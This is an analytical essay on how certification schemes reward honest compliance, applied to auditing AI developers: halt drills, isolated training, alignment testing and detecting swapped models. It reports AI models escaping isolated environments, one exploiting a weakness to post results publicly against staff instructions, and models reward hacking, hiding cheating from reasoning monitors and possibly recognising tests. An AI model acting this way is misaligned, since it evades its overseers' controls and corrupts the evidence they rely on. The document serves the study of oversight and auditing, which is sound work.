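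But business buyers who understand a standard can still be misled about whether a supplier was properly audited against it. Many ask software suppliers for SOC 2 or ISO 27001 reports as evidence that their data will be safe. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork, of fabricating evidence and sending clients to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The allegations are unproven. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that, if the certificates were flawed, the companies that relied on them could face legal liability.

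### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Website owners in the late 1990s had much the same problem as the careful fishing fleet, because visitors could not see what happened to their personal data. TRUSTe, founded as a non-profit in California in 1997, offered a seal to sites that met its privacy requirements. It wrote the requirements, checked the sites and owned the seal. By 2009 it charged sites up to $7,999 a year.

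*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether websites with TRUSTe's seal were better than those without it. A certificate should make buyers more confident only if good companies are more likely to have it than bad ones. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form to count the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

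Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for traffic, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

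Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's ratings also did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which did not ban downloads that contained spyware or limit how many emails a site could send. A site could therefore keep every promise in its privacy policy and still fail Edelman's test. In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts may be right, since applicants can improve a great deal under an undemanding standard and still be worse than average.

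TRUSTe also did little about sites it had already certified. It reported two revocations in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints through its watchdog system and did not require a member to change anything in response to any of them. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after complaints and found no fault. New York's attorney general later discovered that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, despite promising in its privacy policy not to.

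The company's condition for complying helps to explain why untrustworthy sites wanted the seal. Edelman's sample contained 50 such sites with the seal. If about that many held it at any time, two revocations in ten years would mean a yearly chance of exposure of roughly 0.4%. With δ at 0.9 and no further loss, a site would then have complied only if compliance cost less than about 3.5% of the label benefit. This estimate is crude, because many of the 50 sites may not have broken any TRUSTe rule.

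The owner's condition fits less well. TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006, far more than 50. With that many equal licensees, the owner gains from tolerating a known cheat only if the expected loss from doing so is below 0.06% of its income. Yet TRUSTe hardly ever revoked a seal. Its small staff relied mainly on complaints and on the sites' own statements, so it may not have known about many of the cheats. It may also have had little to fear from exposure, because visitors who never learn what a seal is worth do not punish its owner. Having many licensees makes it affordable to expel a cheat, but it does not ensure that the owner looks for cheats or that buyers react to them.

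Edelman suggests that some visitors were naive and that others learned slowly, so later members profited from the good reputation of the earlier ones. The membership lists are consistent with this. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of certified sites were in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures come from applying later ratings to the old lists, which assumes that good sites stayed good and bad ones stayed bad.

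BBBOnLine's privacy seal, a stricter competitor, did somewhat better but stayed small. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which added its own checks. Three of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. The advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and it disappeared among sites with sign-up forms or downloads. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. It later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

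The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, announced a settlement with TRUSTe in November 2014. Its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify every site annually but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies called TRUSTe a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe said it regretted not living up to its own standards, according to Fox Business' *FTC says firm that offered online privacy certificates didn't check compliance*.

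TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review, which was probably less than many of the reviews would have cost. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbade further misrepresentations. Each violation could cost up to $16,000, so the order mattered more for TRUSTe's future conduct than the payment did.

In 2017 TRUSTe also settled with New York's attorney general over its certificates for children's websites. According to the law firm Hunton, the attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of 32 customers for tracking software. The FTC had approved TRUSTe to run the certification programme, so official recognition did not guarantee that the checks took place.

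The seal still exists, and its owner, now called TrustArc, began offering a version for AI in March 2024. The *Responsible AI Certification* covers fairness, safety and security as well as privacy, and includes an annual review. TrustArc assesses the customer, advises it on how to fix any shortcomings and then awards the seal. If TrustArc then failed the customer, it would be conceding that its own advice had not worked, though this does not show that the new certificate is unreliable.

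### Fair trade and organic food

In the cases so far, a company either meets the standard or cheats. Large licensees can also get the standard weakened. Complying then costs less, so it becomes more profitable than cheating and nobody needs to be expelled, but companies with the label are held to a lower standard than before.

*Corporate cooptation of organic and fair trade standards* (Jaffee and Howard, 2009) compares how companies took part in writing and renegotiating the rules for two kinds of food label. Fair trade labels promise better terms for producers in poorer countries, and organic labels restrict how farmers grow food. Campaigners in both movements said companies had co-opted their standards. The labels' commercial success had made them attractive to the large food companies whose practices they were meant to challenge.

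The US Agriculture Department proposed national rules for organic food in 1997, and they became law in 2002. In the years between, large companies bought many small organic producers. Critics later blamed an increase in the non-organic materials allowed in organic food on corporate members of the board that advises on the rules. Some established organic companies avoided the official label, and Jaffee and Howard cite a 2006 statement by Eden Foods explaining why it did so. A reputable company has good reason to avoid a label that it thinks buyers will associate with lower standards.

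Fair trade sales grew from just under $1 billion in 2004 to $11.63 billion in 2018, according to Faunalytics' *Learning From The Fair Trade Movement*, which summarises a review by the Sentience Institute, a research group. Producers received higher prices than in ordinary trade, but workers' wages did not always rise, and the guaranteed minimum price lost much of its value. The review concludes that competing certificates weakened the fair trade label. It also recommends yes-or-no requirements, because flexible ones encourage companies to do only the minimum needed to keep a certificate.

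The history does not prove that companies should have no say. Fair trade would probably have stayed very small without supermarkets and big brands, and a standard written without the companies that must follow it may be unworkable. A standard owner can ask licensees what a rule would cost and whether they can follow it, without letting them vote on it. Licensees can still influence the rules if the owner depends on them for income, because the largest can threaten to leave.

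### Conditions for a licence to reward compliance

1. The label benefit is greater than the cost of real compliance, even after the standard owner makes audits as strict as it intends.
2. The benefit continues from year to year, and companies expect to be around to collect it.
3. Auditors or outsiders are likely to expose a cheat within a few years. If compliance costs half of the label benefit, δ is 0.9 and exposure brings no further loss, the yearly chance has to be at least 11%.
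4. A company that cheats loses its licence for good or for many years, and honest companies rarely lose theirs by mistake.
5. No licensee pays so much of the standard owner's income that expelling it would cost more than a scandal.
6. Buyers hear about failures and react to them. Edelman suggests requiring schemes to publish complaints, and making them liable for negligent certificates so that they suffer even if buyers do not react.
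7. A certifier cannot win business by being lenient. Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, removes most of that incentive, and frequent inspections by the accreditation body reduce it.
8. Buyers know roughly how demanding the standard is and can tell the label from easier ones.
9. Licensees can comment on the standard but cannot control it, and the owner can afford to refuse them.
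10. A company that meets the requirements actually provides what buyers think the label promises.

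## What an auditor can check at an AI developer

A label licence rewards honest companies only if those that cheat face a real chance of being caught. At an AI developer, that chance depends on what an auditor can see. The Marine Stewardship Council's label may seem easier to audit than a developer's promise to test a model carefully, because fish are physical objects.

Certifiers cannot tell from a haddock fillet how the crew caught it, so they rely on records and interviews. An auditor at an AI developer would work in much the same way, using software logs, test results and interviews with staff. The larger differences between the two are that outsiders collect much of the data on fisheries and that scientists broadly agree on how to measure harm to a fish stock.

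### Outside data and an agreed measure of harm

Government scientists survey fish stocks whether or not a fishery wants a label, but almost nobody outside an AI developer routinely measures what happens during training, though outsiders can test the finished model. Occasionally, the victim of an incident has its own evidence. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke out of its isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could then examine its own records.

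OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. These institutions could supply some of the missing outside data, but they would still depend on the developer for access.

An auditor can also compare quantities, much as one might check whether a fish factory sells more fillets than its purchases could yield. Training and running models takes computing power that somebody has to buy or rent, so a large hidden project should show up as computing power that the declared jobs don't account for. The same method can test a claim about monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. Suppose a developer claims to monitor all of its research and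 has used 100,000 chip-hours to run models. Its monitors should have used about 20,000. If the bills show only 8,000, as much as 60% of the activity may have gone unmonitored. OpenAI says the proportion varies a lot between kinds of work, so a gap like this would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove the claim false.

AI auditors have some advantages over fisheries auditors. A developer can save a record of everything a model wrote and did, and can rerun a test on the same version of the model, whereas nobody can repeat a past fishing trip with an observer on board.

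The lack of an agreed measure of harm is harder to make up for. The MSC and its critics argued about where "overfished" begins, but both sides used the maximum sustainable yield as their reference point. Frontier developers instead set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI decides whether a model's hacking ability is "Critical" under a framework it wrote, and Google assesses its models against its own.

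OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the threshold or how to pass it. OpenAI also suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one sign that a model is approaching a threshold. Perplexity tracks a model's capability, so it is more like a trawler's engine power than the state of the fish stock.

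An auditor can therefore establish many facts about an AI developer without knowing how much danger they imply. Of three claims that OpenAI and Google made in late 2026, some would be much easier for an auditor to check than others.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI runs many models in its research, often with access to tools and without a person watching each step. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop these models, and claims the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

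凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how this works. A person or an automated monitor sends Control Room the job's ID number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default.

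This claim includes a number and concerns something OpenAI can do on demand, so an auditor could test it with a drill. The auditor would pick running jobs at random, order them to stop without warning and use an independent clock to time each job's last output. If 59 randomly chosen jobs all stopped in time, the auditor could be 95% confident that at least 95% of jobs would. A separate drill could switch off Control Room to check whether the models stop producing output. The drills would interrupt research, but OpenAI can pause jobs instead of ending them.

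The main risk is a hidden job that is missing from OpenAI's list. An auditor who samples from that list will never pick a job that runs outside the system, and such a job would not need Control Room's permission to continue. Comparing the list with total computing power would help the auditor find missing jobs. The auditor would also need to settle which jobs the claim covers. OpenAI says Control Room connects every research job that runs a model, but 凤凰网 reports that the automatic refusal covers all frontier research and is still being extended to other research. The company's public services use a different system.

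A program that a model started on another machine could keep running after the developer halts the model's output, so a thorough drill would check for that too.

The 35 seconds also excludes the time people take to give the order. Under a rule OpenAI set in August 2026, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the job ran until staff stopped it after two and a half hours.

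An auditor would ask whether this alert fell under the 30-minute rule and, if so, why the job ran so much longer. OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks after the incident. A faster switch would make little difference if staff again took hours to use it, so a buyer who cares about containment should want a drill that runs from a planted warning sign until the model stops.

### Training without live internet access

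OpenAI was already tightening security after the Hugging Face break-in when the September incident happened. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Later that month it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents this isolation as part of its standard practice.

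According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses three barriers. It limits what the model's software is allowed to access, runs each job in a simulated computer separate from the real machine, and blocks connections between the whole cluster and the internet.

To check a claim that a training environment has no outside network access, an auditor could read the network settings and inspect records of traffic at the boundary, preferably records that a cloud provider keeps independently. The auditor could also have a harmless program inside the environment try to contact a server that the auditor controls. A message reaching that server would disprove the claim, but a failed attempt would show only that the routes the program tried were closed that day.

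A test that finds no weaknesses is more convincing when more capable testers have made more attempts. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its barriers. The models found ways out of the simulated computers, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. A company that publishes such findings is probably looking hard for weaknesses. But this is still a first-party assessment, because OpenAI chose the testers, the targets and what to publish. An outside team with the same access could repeat the tests.

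The developer may not know that its claim is false. OpenAI intended its research models to be isolated, but in July one of them reached the internet through a shared internal service for software packages. The company began treating this as a security incident on 5 July, a day after the service became unstable and stopped. An auditor who had visited in June could have read accurate plans, interviewed honest staff and still approved a flawed barrier. By September, monitoring caught a smaller lapse within minutes, an improvement that an auditor could confirm from the logs.

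The wording of the claim leaves other gaps. "Live" access does not rule out training on stored copies of web pages, which may be safe. "Frontier" leaves out smaller models, and a developer could change which models count as frontier. "Training" also ends before the public release. Between the two, employees use the model in their daily work, where, as 日本時事新聞 reports, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's good behaviour at this stage. A customer who read that training was offline might wrongly assume that an unreleased model could not go online.

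A certifier would need to state which models, machines and stages of work the claim covers, much as a fishery certificate specifies a stock and a type of fishing gear.

### Whether Gemini 4 Argon sabotaged its monitors

Google's claim is about how a model behaves, which is harder to check. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

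An auditor could check the literal claim by reading the complete test transcripts. The auditor would also need Google's definition of sabotage, the number of attempts, the exact version of the model and the results of any tests that Google ran but did not report. If developers had trained the model on similar scenarios, a good result might show only that the model had learned them. With access to the model, an outside team could rerun Google's tests and then try others that Google had not seen.

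Unlike a fishery audit, an audit of an AI developer needs tests the developer has not seen. The MSC can publish every scoring rule because a fishery that prepares for the audit by letting its stock recover has done what the standard is meant to achieve. A developer that trains a model on the exact test questions, however, may have fixed only the model's answers to those questions. The owner of an AI standard could publish what it expects of a model but would have to keep some tests secret.

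Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Outside testing makes a developer's results more credible, but its value depends on what the testers are allowed to see. One of Google's disclosures shows how much they could miss if they saw only the finished model.

### A mistake that only insiders could find

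Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text because it often reveals when a model is planning to "reward hack", which means to earn a high score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a fault in the grading.

In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

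The penalty had mostly taught the model to stop mentioning its cheating, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation, although two small runs are not much evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

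Google says the run was not part of any product. An outsider would have had no reason to suspect the run existed, and could not have found the cause without the training records and copies of the model from the start and end of the run. Google found the mistake and published it, and Dragan and Popa cite it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Another developer could make the same mistake in a product, see cleaner reasoning and believe its model had improved.

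If the developer recorded which parts of the model's output the grader saw in each run, an auditor could check whether they included the model's reasoning. Without that record, tidy reasoning is poor evidence that a model behaves well. OpenAI's halt system has the same problem, because some of its alerts come from monitors that read a model's reasoning.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Suppose a model takes 300 independent tests and never sabotages its monitors. If real use resembles the tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model would sabotage its monitors in fewer than 1% of similar tasks. But if the model performs a million such tasks a day, the result is still compatible with nearly 10,000 acts of sabotage a day. Showing that sabotage is much rarer than this would take far more tests.

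Models can also behave differently in real use than in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. It had gone through the usual evaluations, but when employees began using it, it did things those evaluations had not captured. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to the company's internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions, then published the results on a public website. Earlier models had stopped when they met such obstacles. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, and then allowed limited use again under closer monitoring.

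People can test only for what they have thought of. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was exceptionally good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because no test for it existed yet.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Google's safety report discusses this possibility and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Similarly, fishing crews may take more care when an observer is on board, which is one reason observations from a small share of trips can mislead a certifier.

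A pass is stronger evidence of safety when a dangerous model would have been more likely to fail. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its monitors in real use, and that a safe model always passes.

| Chance that the tests catch a dangerous model | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

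If a dangerous model usually recognises the tests and behaves well in them, a pass barely changes the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would recognise those too.

Auditors can partly measure how good the tests are. A developer could train a model to misbehave in a known way and check whether testers find the fault without being told about it. OpenAI did something related with its monitoring system after the failures in internal use. It recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and judged everything they missed to be minor. Such exercises show how well tests and monitors detect familiar faults, but a capable model might have a new fault and hide it better than the planted ones.

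An auditor learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a model sabotages its monitors once under fair conditions, the auditor knows that it can and sometimes does. A certifier could reasonably refuse a certificate over one serious failure without treating a clean record as proof of safety.

### Four levels of assurance

A certificate based on a few tests of a finished model deserves less confidence than one based on months of auditing inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. In each area, auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

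| Level | Access and what auditors can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly judge one system | The most thorough existing practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
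| AAL-3 | Auditors have deeper access, take less for granted and examine the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can verify enough for themselves to rule out deception on any important matter | Not yet feasible |

Auditors might need information on how models work internally, how they are trained and how computing power is allocated, along with governance records and interviews with staff. They would see more of this at higher levels. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse material that the auditors aren't allowed to see directly and summarise it for them, though they would have to trust that system.

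Checking the three claims would require different audit levels. An AAL-1 audit could include the 35-second drill if OpenAI supplied the list of jobs. Checking that the list was complete would be closer to AAL-2, because it would require records from across the company. Checking for a penalty on written reasoning would also be closer to AAL-2, because the evidence is in the training records. An auditor would need something like AAL-4 to rule out internet access in any frontier training at the company, even if managers were determined to hide it.

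The MSC's audits do not reach AAL-4 either. Its certifiers do not claim to have ruled out a conspiracy between a fleet and its observers. It would be unreasonable to reject AI audits merely because they fall short of that level. But there is a case for demanding more of AI developers than the MSC demands of fisheries, because a fishery that deceives its certifier mostly harms fish and other fishers, while a developer's false claim could conceal a much greater danger.

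AI evaluators have often had less access than a fisheries certifier. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on publicly available information and products. Developers that gave more access did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could strongly influence what evaluators examined, when they examined it and what they published. Readers therefore might not know whether a company had softened or withheld a bad result.

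The paper has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Those organisations would probably gain work if developers had to be audited, which is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully. But these authors also know from experience what access developers give.

Since then outsiders have looked further inside at least one developer. 日本時事新聞 reports that after the July break-in, OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, while the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published independent reports. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release, so tests of public products would not have covered it. These investigations followed a known failure, but auditors doing routine checks have to find failures that nobody has reported. It is unclear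 whether a developer would be as open with them when it had no incident to explain.

AI audits would also be more confidential than fishery assessments, whose conclusions critics can test against published stock estimates. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shortened or redacted version to everyone else. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a security weakness would help attackers. But outsiders could not rescore the evidence, so they would have to trust the auditor more.

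### Auditing procedures, records and drills

An auditor can check whether a developer does what it promised, even if nobody can measure how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. For example, the auditor can find out whether staff ran the required tests before release and whether an alert reached the right people within half an hour. The model cannot change these facts by behaving well during the audit.

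Sampling makes such checks affordable. Suppose a developer recorded 100 serious alerts in a year and mishandled five. An auditor who examined ten at random would have a 42% chance of finding at least one mishandled alert. Examining 45 would raise the chance to 95%. If the log were complete and the standard owner treated the finding as cheating, even the 42% chance would exceed the 11% yearly chance of exposure needed in the earlier example, where compliance cost half the label benefit.

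The developer keeps the log, so it might be incomplete. An auditor could trigger a few harmless alerts without telling the monitoring team and then look for them in the log. This would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat.

OpenAI already has several rules an auditor could test in this way. It monitors all training and evaluation that involves tools for models above a certain capability, and it admits that its earlier monitoring did not cover all such work. It says it investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. An auditor could compare the employees' proposals with the incidents the company published and ask about any differences.

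Auditors would have more to examine if AI developers wrote safety cases, which are structured documents that explain why a system is acceptably safe and give the evidence for each step. An auditor could then look for a missing step or a test that does not support its conclusion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce these documents before they continue frontier training. OpenAI describes them as a long-term aim and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they become more capable.

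A company can follow every procedure an auditor checks and still release a dangerous model. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling. For example, a 30-minute deadline for reviewing alerts is useless if the monitors miss the behaviour that matters. Auditors may also favour whatever is easiest to count, and developers may then spend more effort on paperwork than on testing whether their safeguards work.

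Drills reduce this problem because they test whether a safeguard works. An auditor can plant a warning sign and time the developer's response, which tests containment in a way that reading a policy cannot. Repeated drills would also show whether the developer responds more slowly as its models grow and it runs more jobs. Drills cannot cover an emergency that nobody has imagined, and a developer might change its model or procedures soon after one.

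The MSC audits procedures too, but a well-managed fishery still fails if its stock score is too low. An AI standard made up of procedures and drills would have no equivalent to that score. Its label could truthfully read that an auditor had checked whether the developer follows its safety framework and can stop its models on command, but not "certified safe AI", because no auditor can currently establish that a model is safe.

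## Tying a certificate to the AI system that users receive

A certifier may test a model thoroughly, but six months later a customer may be using a different system, because the developer has updated the model or the customer reaches it through another company's app. The MSC deals with the same problem through its chain of custody.

Comparing quantities, as auditors do for fish, works less well for AI because copying a model costs almost nothing, so one certified model can supply any number of products. Running a model does cost money, and larger models need more computing power for each answer, so a company that hosts one has a reason to substitute something cheaper. A chain of custody for AI therefore has to connect the certificate to the answers users receive.

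### What the certificate should name

A fishery certificate covers fishing for a particular stock with a particular type of gear. An AI certificate could cover a model version, a product built on it, or the whole developer.

| Unit of certification | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces | Instructions, filters and tools that someone adds later |
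| Product | The model together with its instructions, filters and tools | The same model in other products, and models that never reach customers |
| Whole developer | Security, release decisions, handling of incidents and internal models | What other companies do with the developer's models |

A model version is the easiest thing to identify on a certificate, because anyone with the weights can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. But a chatbot's behaviour also depends on its instructions and filters, so a certificate for the whole product gives buyers more of the information they want. Neither kind of certificate would have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

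Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, partly because a model can do harm even if it never leaves the company. Cost is another reason. They loosely estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels costs $300,000 to $600,000. A developer that paid for separate audits of six model versions a year would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million, much of it on re-examining management that had hardly changed. A company certificate with a list of approved models and products would avoid some of this repetition. A product could carry the label only if it was on the list and the company's certificate was current.

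Products that other firms make with a certified model need a further rule. It could follow the MSC's rule for fish in sealed packs, under which a seller needs its own certificate if it opens the pack. A reseller that passes on a model's answers unchanged could rely on the developer's certificate, but an app maker that writes new instructions for the model or trains it further would need a check of its own.

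### How the model behind an answer can change

Some changes are routine, such as when a developer updates a model to fix a fault, or a host quantizes it, storing its weights with less precision to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that hosts may also send requests to a different version when the usual one is busy, and that even subtle changes might affect a model's safety. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to save money, including replacing the hidden instructions, dropping earlier parts of a conversation and giving the model less time to reason.

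Some changes are not the host's choice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran on altered instructions while serving users. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The weights could have been identical throughout, in which case a certificate that named only the model version would have remained accurate even though the instructions had changed.

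Resellers create another opportunity for users to receive a system other than the certified one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. (An API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another.) One of these services claimed to sell access to GPT-5, but its answers to two sets of test questions differed statistically from the official model's.

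### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only the text of the models' replies. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the replies position by position. The two models probably differ if replies from the same source resemble each other noticeably more than replies from different sources do.

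The test used an average of 10 replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts and had a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its median power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% for differences caused by quantization or by a hidden watermark in the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by one provider, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. False alarms alone would have produced one or two. Each audit cost less than $1. A difference does not prove dishonesty, since the provider may have implemented a setting badly.

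Chauvin and colleagues use a more sensitive signal, the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a probability and then draws one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The researchers repeatedly send the letter "x" and record these values for the first token of the reply. The values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, for example because successive requests run on different chips.

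Suppose a certifier takes four readings for one token on the day of certification and four more a month later.

| | Log probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Day of certification | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −0.505 |
| A month later | −0.56, −0.58, −0.55, −0.59 | −0.570 |

The averages differ by 0.065. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the certifier pools the eight readings and works through all 70 ways of dividing them into two groups of four. If nothing had changed, every division would be equally likely. Only the actual division and the same division with the groups swapped produce a gap this large, so the probability of such a gap by chance is 2/70, or 2.9%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the certifier concludes that something has changed. The full test works the same way but averages the gaps for several tokens. It also uses a random selection of divisions,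 because with more readings there are too many to list.

A 5% threshold is too loose for hourly monitoring because it would produce about 438 false alarms a year at each endpoint. So when Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, they counted a change only if the gap was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

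Hourly monitoring with log probabilities costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the text test. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The method also cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware.

### Partial swaps and recognised tests

A provider can make a swap harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of replies from a quantized version of the model, Gao's test did no better than chance.

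A newer test, TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026), looks for individual replies that would be very surprising coming from the claimed model. It first adjusts for settings that affect all the replies, such as how randomly the model chooses its words. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. An audit required less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes of computing. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the claimed model.

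The test did worst in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. It detected practically none of the 10% swaps. This matters for certification because an outdated version might lack the improvements that earned the certificate.

A certifier that tested an honest endpoint every month at the 6.9% false-alarm rate would more likely than not raise at least one false alarm a year, assuming the results were independent. Repeating the test would not always help, because an unusual but honest setting could trigger it again. The certifier should therefore ask questions about an alarm before suspending the certificate.

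Some alarms also reflect real changes that may not matter. The audit described in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time, a large change in reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it answers) 61% of the time, and a slight change in randomness 8% of the time. The certificate would have to state whether a large change in reasoning effort counts as a different product.

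Closed models are harder to check because outsiders do not have the weights. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), customers can only compare a service with its own past answers. A certifier could do better by running the certified version on the developer's premises during the audit and recording its replies for later comparison. When other companies resell a closed model, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares their service with the original vendor's, which takes at most a few hundred tokens of output.

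A dishonest provider may recognise published test prompts and send only those to the certified model. Certifiers would therefore need to send fresh prompts from ordinary customer accounts. They would also need to include some prompts that a safety filter ought to block. Everyday questions alone would not reveal that a provider had switched off a filter that affects only dangerous requests, because the answers would stay the same.

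### Hardware attestation

Providers that cooperate can offer stronger evidence by running the system in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of some processors that other software cannot read or alter. The processor computes and signs a hash of the program and weights loaded there, which a user can compare with the hash of the certified version. This comparison has no sampling error, so it can reveal even a small change to the weights.

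Attestation adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip and found that attestation reduced total output by less than 3% when the chip handled 64 requests at once. The first token took 9–16% longer to reach users. They think the main obstacle is persuading providers to adopt attestation.

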